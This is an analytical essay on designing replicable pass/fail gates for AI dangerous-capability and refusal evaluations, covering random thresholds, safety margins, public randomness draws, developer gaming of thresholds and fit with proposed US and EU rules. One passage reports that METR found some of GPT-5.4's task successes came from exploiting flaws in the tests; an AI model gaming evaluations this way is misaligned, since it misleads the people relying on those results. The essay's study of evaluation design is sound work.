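Teams that test dangerous capabilities often change the true rate between runs on purpose, because developers want to know what a model can do in the hands of a skilled attacker. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends the strongest credible setup for such tests, including the best tools and a large computing budget. It cites a hacking evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with performance still rising at the highest budget.

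A team that repeats a test six months later will probably have better tools. If those tools raise a model's success rate from 54% to 57%, and the random threshold r is drawn from between 52.5% and 57.5%, the two runs will give opposite verdicts about 60% of the time, however many tasks they use. The later verdict is the better guide to the danger, so forcing it to match the earlier one would be a mistake.

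Human review can also change the result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and removing those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. To reach the same verdict, two teams therefore need a shared rule for which successes count.

A developer could run two tests. One would use a fixed setup and a random threshold, so that an outside auditor could check the reported verdict. The other would use the strongest setup available at the time, and the developer would base its safeguards on that result.

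### A threshold below the danger level

An alert threshold can protect against noise without being random. Suppose a success rate of 60% on a set of dangerous tasks would be unacceptable. The developer can place the alert low enough that a model at 60% triggers it in 99% of runs. The necessary margin depends on the number of independent tasks:

| Tasks | Standard error at 60%, in points | Highest alert threshold that misses 1% of runs at 60% |
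|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.7 | 42% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 48.6% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 54.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 58.4% |

The alert can still flip on a rerun for a model whose true rate is at the threshold, but that model is below the danger level, so a missed alert does not let a dangerous model through. The flip only affects whether the developer does some extra work.

For a developer who mainly wants to catch dangerous models, a margin of about five points is much better than the random threshold in the capability gate described earlier. The margin works with 500 tasks, whereas keeping the flip chance at 5% with r between 52.5% and 57.5% took 50,400 tasks.

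The extra work can take substantial computing power, though. After deciding that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model ran with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. A company facing this burden has a reason to dispute an alert, and an auditor who gets a different result on a rerun can't easily tell noise from a dishonest report. A random threshold has an advantage here, provided the test is large enough.

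A margin may also have to allow for progress between assessments, which can change scores far more than sampling noise does. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models rose from 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 to 76% in November. A margin large enough for another jump of 49 points would be almost ten times the margin needed to cover sampling noise on a 500-task test. If models always improved in such large steps, only about one in five would ever land in a band ten points wide, where a rerun could flip the result.

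### An "inconclusive" verdict

A developer could also treat close results as inconclusive. Suppose a model passes if it succeeds on at most 52.5% of 500 tasks, fails if it succeeds on more than 57.5%, and gets no verdict in between. If the model's true success rate is 55%, two runs give opposite verdicts 3.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a single threshold at 55%.

The two runs still report different categories 42% of the time, because each has a 13% chance of passing the model and a 13% chance of failing it. The gate now has two thresholds, and a model whose true rate is exactly at one of them, 52.5%, will get different verdicts in about half of all pairs of runs, usually "pass" and "inconclusive".

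Whether this matters depends on how the developer treats an inconclusive result. If it applies the same safeguards as after a failure, only the lower line has any effect, and the gate is equivalent to an ordinary one with its threshold at 52.5%. Anthropic does this as a precaution when it applies safeguards to a model that may not have crossed a threshold. OpenAI also acted before reaching a final conclusion, on the basis that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. In both cases, the most important question is whether the company can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

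The middle category is more useful if it leads to new evidence, as a deep dive does. In that case, it works better than a random threshold for a developer with only a few hundred tasks, because it makes direct contradictions between pass and fail rare without requiring more tasks. If the developer needs all three categories to be stable, it can shift both lines by the same random amount. As long as the lines are at least as far apart as the range of the shift, each true rate can be close to only one of them, and the flip chance is again about 1.13σ/w.

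### Doing the same thing after either verdict

A developer can also deal with an uncertain verdict by not making important decisions depend on it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its policy required an analysis of sabotage risk only for models above the threshold. But Anthropic had already promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.6 needed the analysis whatever the verdict.

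OpenAI took a similar approach to hacking in December 2025. Axios reported that the company was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level.

This stops the flip from being a practical problem and needs no additional test items. It works best for precautions that are a small burden compared with the harm they prevent, such as writing a report or preparing safeguards early. Applying the most burdensome safeguards to every model would waste effort on harmless ones, so developers still need to tell models apart. Anthropic's promise also includes a threshold, since someone has to decide whether a model is "clearly" more capable than Opus 4.5.

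### A single official run

A regulator could instead have the developer test the model once and treat that result as final, even if a later run would have gone the other way. This prevents a rerun from changing the verdict without extra testing, but it doesn't make the verdict more reliable.

The official run has to be chosen in advance. With a threshold of 54.9% and a test of 500 tasks, a dangerous model with a true rate of 60% passes 1% of the time. A developer who tests that model privately 20 times, with fresh tasks each time, has an 18% chance of at least one pass. If the developer can then call that run the official one, the test is far weaker than it appears. A model right at the threshold has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

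A single run makes most sense when nobody could repeat the test properly. A laboratory trial may take too long to repeat, and test questions lose their value once they become public. In such cases, a random threshold can't help runs agree, because there will be no second run, even if a regulator would accept one. It only adds more chance to a result that already depends on the random sample.

If an auditor will rerun the test, a shared random threshold r can help them check whether the developer measured the first result honestly. With the same r and a large enough sample, the two runs would rarely disagree, so a disagreement would give the auditor grounds to investigate. Finality, the rule that only the first result counts, doesn't provide this check.

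### Combining a random threshold with a margin

A developer can place the entire range of r below the danger level. It can then choose a wide range without letting dangerous models pass, since even the highest possible r leaves a safe margin. The table compares four alerts for a danger level of 60%, each using 500 independent tasks:

| Alert threshold | Dangerous model at 60% escapes the alert | Highest flip chance at any true rate | Model at 40% triggers the alert |
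|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 55% | 1.3% | 50% | almost never |
| Fixed at 50% | under 0.001% | 50% | almost never |
| Random, 52.5% to 57.5% | 2.8% | 39% | almost never |
| Random, 30% to 50% | under 0.001% | about 12.5% | 50% |

The last alert is safer and more stable than the one with r between 52.5% and 57.5%, and it needs no additional tasks. About 3,200 tasks would reduce its highest chance of flipping to 5%, while the narrow range would need 16 times as many. The wide range also limits the effect of better testing tools: if they shift the score by three points within the range, the verdict flips about 15% of the time instead of 60%.

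Drawing the threshold from a wide range causes more false alarms. A model at 40% is far below the danger level, but it triggers the alert in half of all draws. That is reasonable if an alert leads to a short review or a few more tests. If it leads to a pause in development, the developer may prefer a narrower range and a larger test, or a two-stage process in which the random threshold triggers only the review.

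A shared random threshold would fit best with Google's alert thresholds and OpenAI's indicative thresholds, because both are supposed to warn of danger before the company makes a final judgement. Each company would have to commit to a score, a band and a test source for the alert. Experts could still decide what to do after the alert, and the random threshold would make two teams more likely to start from the same result.

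## Who draws the random threshold, and when

With 148,000 prompts per run, the refusal test has a 5% flip chance, but that figure is an average over every threshold the developer might draw. The main objection to the method is that a real test uses only one of them. For a model with a true rate of 3%, the chance that two runs disagree depends on where r has landed:

| Threshold drawn | Chance that two runs disagree |
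|---|---|
| 3.00% | 50% |
| 3.02% | 44% |
| 3.05% | 23% |
| 3.10% | 2% |
| 3.20% | under 0.01% |

About 83% of draws give this model a flip chance below 5%, and the other 17% give it one between 5% and 50%.

Drawing again whenever the measured rate lands within, say, 0.1 points of r replaces the border at r with two new ones, at r − 0.1 and r + 0.1. One team may measure a gap of 0.09 points and redraw, while another measures 0.11 and keeps the old threshold.

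### When models crowd the line

As the refusal test showed, if true rates are spread evenly over the threshold range, results flip no more often on average with a fixed threshold than with a random one. Real models may not be spread evenly. With a fixed threshold, the average chance of a flip is roughly 1.13σ times the density of models at the threshold (the share of all models per percentage point). If developers have tuned every model to a true rate between 2.9% and 3.0%, that density is high, and results flip about 25% of the time with a threshold fixed at 3%, but only 5% of the time with a random threshold that the developers could not foresee. If developers instead keep true rates well away from 3%, results almost never flip with the fixed threshold and flip more often with the random one.

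Which of these happens depends on how developers tune their models. A developer who wants a 99% chance of passing a gate fixed at 3% needs a true rate about 0.1 percentage points below that, and two runs on such a model disagree only 2% of the time. A developer who keeps adjusting the model and stops as soon as it passes a private test has no such margin. Impagliazzo and colleagues describe a similar habit among researchers, who try many combinations of data and methods and report only the most significant results.

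### Known, hidden or redrawn

The random threshold protects against crowding only if developers can't tune their models to it. If a regulator announces in January that r is 2.81%, and developers finish their models in June, then 2.81% is just another fixed threshold. Models tuned until they pass will end up just below it, and the chance of a flip returns to 25%.

Keeping r secret helps only for a short time if the regulator uses the same r for every submission. Suppose a developer can vary a model's true rate by adjusting a filter that blocks suspicious requests. The developer submits a version at 3%. If it fails, r is probably below 3%, so the developer submits the next version at 2.75%. Each verdict halves the range that could contain r. After four verdicts, a range one point wide has shrunk to 0.06 points, not much more than the standard error of 0.044 points. Developers who compare their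 verdicts need fewer submissions each.

The secret also has to come out eventually, because an outside team that wants to check a verdict needs r.

The regulator could avoid both problems by drawing a new r for every attempt, but then a developer can simply keep trying until a lenient threshold comes up. With 148,000 prompts per attempt, the chance of at least one pass is approximately:

| Attempts | Model at 3.2% | Model at 3.4% | Model at 4% |
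|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | almost never |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | almost never |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | almost never |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% | almost never |

Retries don't get a model at 4% through, because r is never above 3.5%. But they make the gate much more lenient than the regulator intended. The highest of ten draws averages 3.41%, so a developer willing to keep retrying faces something close to a fixed threshold at the top of the range.

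Allowing one draw per model is not enough to stop this, because a developer can retrain a rejected model slightly, rename it and claim another draw.

### One draw after the models are frozen

A better arrangement is a single public draw on a fixed date that sets the threshold for every model submitted by then. Developers can't target a threshold that hasn't been drawn, and they can't learn anything about the next one from a verdict in this round. They can still retry, but the schedule limits how often. With quarterly draws, a model at 3.4% has a 34% chance of passing at least once in a year. Annual draws would cut that to 10%, but a developer who just missed the deadline would have to wait nearly a year.

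The draw could work like this:

1. Before the deadline, each developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the model's files. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files.
2. The regulator publishes the ambiguous band, the range of r, the source of the test items, the grader and the formula that will turn a public random number into a threshold.
3. At a stated time after the deadline, everyone reads the number and computes r.
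4. Every team that tests one of the submitted models uses that r, including any team that reruns the test later.

The formula can be simple. For example, suppose the public number is a long string of hexadecimal digits, which run from 0 to F, and starts with 4F. Those two digits represent 79 out of 256, or 0.31, so r lies 31% of the way from 2.5% to 3.5%, at 2.81%. Using more digits gives a finer threshold. The regulator has to publish the formula before the number appears. Otherwise, someone who had seen the number could pick between two thresholds by choosing whether to count up from 2.5% or down from 3.5%.

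Suitable sources of public randomness already exist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes 512 fresh random bits every minute. Users have to trust NIST, however, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, where recent bills in Congress would also place the AI regulator. A developer who suspected the regulator of rigging the draw might therefore distrust NIST as well. A network called drand, run by several organisations, produces each number only when enough of them cooperate, so no single member can predict or steer the result.

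A public draw can still be unfair. In the 1969 US draft lottery, officials drew capsules containing birth dates in front of television cameras. They had mixed the capsules badly, and men born late in the year were more likely to be called up early.

A sealed commitment is an alternative to a public source. The regulator picks r, adds a long random string, and publishes a hash of the two together. After the models are frozen, the regulator reveals both, and anyone can check that they match the hash. Without the added string, a developer could hash every plausible threshold and see which one matched.

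The seal proves that the regulator chose r in advance, but not that the choice was random. Manuel Blum's 1981 method for tossing a coin by telephone fixes this. The regulator commits to a secret number between 0 and 1, the developer then announces a number, and the regulator reveals the secret. They add the two numbers and keep the fractional part. If the secret is 0.62 and the developer says 0.69, the sum is 1.31, which leaves 0.31 and again puts r at 2.81%. The result is uniformly random if either side chose at random. The regulator could still refuse to reveal an unwelcome number, so the rules need a default for that case, such as an automatic pass.

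Teams also have to decide whether to measure before or after they learn r. A team that knows r is 2.81% and has measured 2.82% may feel pressure to look again at a few borderline responses. If the team records its measured rate before the draw, it can't adjust that rate to land on one side of r. But early stopping requires knowing r during the test, because it compares interim results with r. A sealed commitment allows a compromise in which the testers know r and the developer does not.

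### If somebody picks the seed

A developer could cheat by picking the threshold instead of drawing it at random. Hopkins and colleagues consider a dishonest scientist who does this but otherwise follows the published procedure. They point out that their algorithms are accurate for every possible value of the threshold r, so a chosen r can't produce a completely wrong result. It can only change the outcome of cases inside the ambiguous band.

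In the refusal test, a cheating developer would do best to choose r = 3.5%. A model at 3.4% would then pass nearly every time instead of in one draw out of ten. A model at 4% would still fail with 148,000 prompts, but might pass with far fewer. A rival or a hostile official who picked r = 2.5% could block a model at 2.6%, but not one at 2%.

Rerunning the test does not expose a developer who picks a convenient r and then measures honestly, because every later team uses the same r and confirms the result. A second team would probably get a different verdict if the measurements were faked. Only a record of the draw can reveal that the developer chose r, or generated ten random seeds in private and published the most lenient.

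Hopkins and colleagues also assume that either verdict is acceptable inside the band. That is doubtful if passing a dangerous model does far more harm than delaying a safe one. Suppose delaying a model does one unit of harm. Releasing it does no additional harm if its true rate is 2%, and the harm rises linearly to 100 units at 4%. Releasing a model at 3% then does 50 units of harm, compared with one for blocking it. A dishonest r of 3.5% lets the model through and results in all 50 units, but even with an honest draw the expected harm is 25.5 units, because the model passes half the time.

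So the main problem in this case is that the band is set too high. With these losses, blocking has a lower expected loss than releasing for any model above 2.02%, and a band that runs up to 4% wrongly counts most of those models as borderline. The developer should move the whole band down, for example to between 1% and 2%. At worst, a rigged seed would then lead to the release of a model with a small expected loss, or delay a good one at a loss of one unit. The narrower band requires about 301,000 prompts per run for a 5% chance of a flip, roughly twice as many as before.

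### Older uses of chance in decisions

Statisticians have argued about random verdicts since the 1930s. In Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory, a test should wrongly reject a true hypothesis with a set probability, often 5%. A test based on counts often can't match that probability exactly, because counts are whole numbers. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the chance of nine or more heads is 1.1%, and the chance of eight or more is 5.5%. To reach exactly 5%, the statistician rejects fairness at nine or ten heads and, at exactly eight, uses a random number to reject it with 89% probability.

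Textbooks teach these randomized tests, but practitioners hardly ever use them. One complaint is that two scientists with identical data can reach opposite conclusions because of a random number unrelated to the coin. If each saw eight heads and drew a private random number, they would disagree 19% of the time. A shared threshold fixes this, since two teams with identical measurements always get the same verdict, but the deeper complaint remains that an irrelevant number affects the conclusion.

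Geyer and Meeden proposed in 2005 that statisticians report the probability of rejection instead of drawing a random number. A gate could similarly report the share of possible thresholds under which a model fails, which is 65% for a measured rate of 3.15%. That share is informative whatever the value of r, but a release decision still needs a yes or a no.

Another objection, from decision theory, is that anyone who can assign probabilities to the possible true rates can find a rule without randomness that does at least as well on average. This is why the fixed and random thresholds tied when the true rates were evenly spread. Randomness is useful when the decision-maker wants a worst-case guarantee or faces an opponent who reacts to the rule.

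Two methods from 2015 deal with such reactions by analysts who test many models on the same hidden data. Thresholdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the gap is below a threshold with random noise added, the analyst gets back the training score and learns almost nothing about the hidden data. If the gap is larger, the analyst gets the hidden score with some noise and uses up part of a fixed budget. In one experiment with random labels, ordinary reuse of the hidden data produced an apparent accuracy of 63%, while Thresholdout correctly showed that the models did no better than guessing.

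The Ladder, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, protects the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. It reports a new score only when that score beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The basic version uses no randomness and works by limiting what each submission reveals.

The refusal test leaks different information: its prompts are new each time, so a developer who submits repeatedly learns about r rather than the prompts. A pass/fail verdict already reveals as little as an answer can, so the most useful idea to borrow is a limit on the number of attempts. If a regulator had to reuse hidden prompts, a replicable rule would help, because its verdict seldom depends on the particular sample. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that such rules need about as much data for questions chosen in response to earlier answers as for questions fixed in advance.

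Uncertain rules can discourage gaming. Braverman and Garg showed in 2020 that accepting some applicants at random can remove their incentive to inflate their scores. Suppose a release is worth $10 million to a developer, and each 0.1-point reduction in the measured failure rate costs $1.5 million in changes that make the model no safer. If the threshold is known to be 3%, a developer at 3.1% spends $1.5 million and gains $10 million. If r has yet to be drawn between 2.5% and 3.5%, the same change raises the chance of passing by only 10 percentage points. That increase is worth $1 million, which is less than the change costs, so the developer doesn't make it.

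The random threshold also discourages real safety improvements if they too cost $1.5 million per 0.1 points. Braverman and Garg also found that once applicants have stopped polishing their scores, the decision-maker would do better with a plain cut-off, and so has a reason to abandon the random rule. A regulator would therefore need to be bound by the draw in advance. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) found that workers who don't know how their employer will weight two tasks balance their effort more evenly but bear more risk. Developers waiting for a draw would bear a similar risk.

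### Could a law accept a drawn threshold?

A law normally has to treat equal cases equally. If two developers each have a model at 3% and the regulator draws a separate threshold for each, the models get opposite verdicts half the time. With one draw for both, this happens only 5% of the time. A threshold fixed at 3% would also give them opposite verdicts half the time, because of measurement noise. Equal treatment is therefore a strong reason to use the same draw for every model in a round. A shared draw doesn't help a developer whose model fails in March if an equally risky one passes in June.

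Hopkins and colleagues make a related point about science, where luck already affects which results count as significant. They imagine experiments with 100 yes/no observations each, in which an event happens 50% of the time if there is no effect and 60% if there is one. A result counts as significant if the event occurs at least 63 times. A real effect meets that standard only 31% of the time, so two honest experiments on it disagree 43% of the time. Under a replicable rule, nearly all of this luck comes from the draw instead of the data, and the draw happens once, in public.

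Governments use lotteries to choose among equally qualified people, as with US diversity visas. They are much less willing to let chance decide whether somebody has met a standard, and American judges have been disciplined for settling cases with a coin toss. A randomly drawn threshold is therefore easier to defend as a lottery among equally qualified models. The regulator would have to say openly that either result is acceptable for any model in the band, and that a developer who wants certainty must get below the band.

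That would be awkward to say about catastrophic risk, but it may still be better than giving no criteria. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four members of Congress from both parties asked for the technical evaluations and the review process behind the decision, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Sam Liccardo's office. In their letter, as quoted by his office, they also asked about the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticised the lack of due process for Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI then held back the broad launch of GPT-5.6 until the government approved it.

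Three bills would put such decisions on a firmer footing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block models that seem unacceptably dangerous, and set safety standards |
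| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

A shared threshold would be most useful under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. If several private organisations test models for approval, a developer whose model fails with one may try another. Using the same r everywhere would stop developers from shopping for a lenient threshold, though not for a lenient grader. Second opinions may soon be common anyway, since Hashim and colleagues report that the White House wants frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

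A threshold drawn only after the model is finished would fit less easily with the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, the sponsors promise strong oversight with due process, and Representative Celeste Maloy says the bill gives companies "clear rules". With such a threshold, a company can't know in advance whether a model inside the band complies, although the rule is clear in the sense that anyone can check how it was applied.

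A regulator would find it harder to give reasons for a random threshold than to give notice of it. Courts in the United States can strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. The regulator can explain why the band runs from 2% to 4% and why a draw inside it prevents gaming, but its only reason for setting the threshold at 2.81% rather than 3.2% is the draw itself. Many legal limits, such as speed limits and voting ages, are arbitrary in this way, but legislators choose them once and publish them before anyone has to comply.

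This matters most for emergency powers. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that the Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. A measured rate of 3.15% against a drawn threshold of 2.81% would be a weak basis, because the same measurement would have passed under 35% of the possible thresholds. A drawn threshold is better suited to routine approvals, where the regulator can defend the band when it makes the rule and then apply the rule mechanically.

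The July version would also let a final order lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If such orders rested on the refusal test and each finding used a new draw, a model at 3.4% would have a 10% chance of release every 90 days, and the average wait for release would be about two and a half years. If the original r were kept, each fresh finding would depend on the new measurement and not on a new draw.

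The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves more room for a random threshold. Under this voluntary 2025 code, developers of the most advanced models should define measurable risk tiers, justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, include a safety margin, and make their evaluations reproducible. Because each company writes its own criteria, it could include a random threshold and argue that this makes verdicts easier to reproduce. The company would then be drawing its own r, so the EU's AI Office, which oversees the code, would have good reason to insist on a public source of randomness.

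Any such system also needs an appeals process. A developer could challenge the band, the record of the draw or the measurement, but an appeal that led to a new draw would be another retry. If the developer challenges the measurement, the test should therefore be rerun with the same r.

Even then, the 5% flip chance doesn't apply, because developers appeal mostly when they have narrowly failed. If r is 2.81% and a model measures 2.83%, the model has about a 37% chance of passing a second run of 148,000 prompts, assuming nothing else is known about its true rate. If the second run replaced the first, every narrow failure would be worth appealing. The appeal body could instead pool the two samples and compare the combined rate with r. The developer would then need a second result clearly below r to overturn the first.
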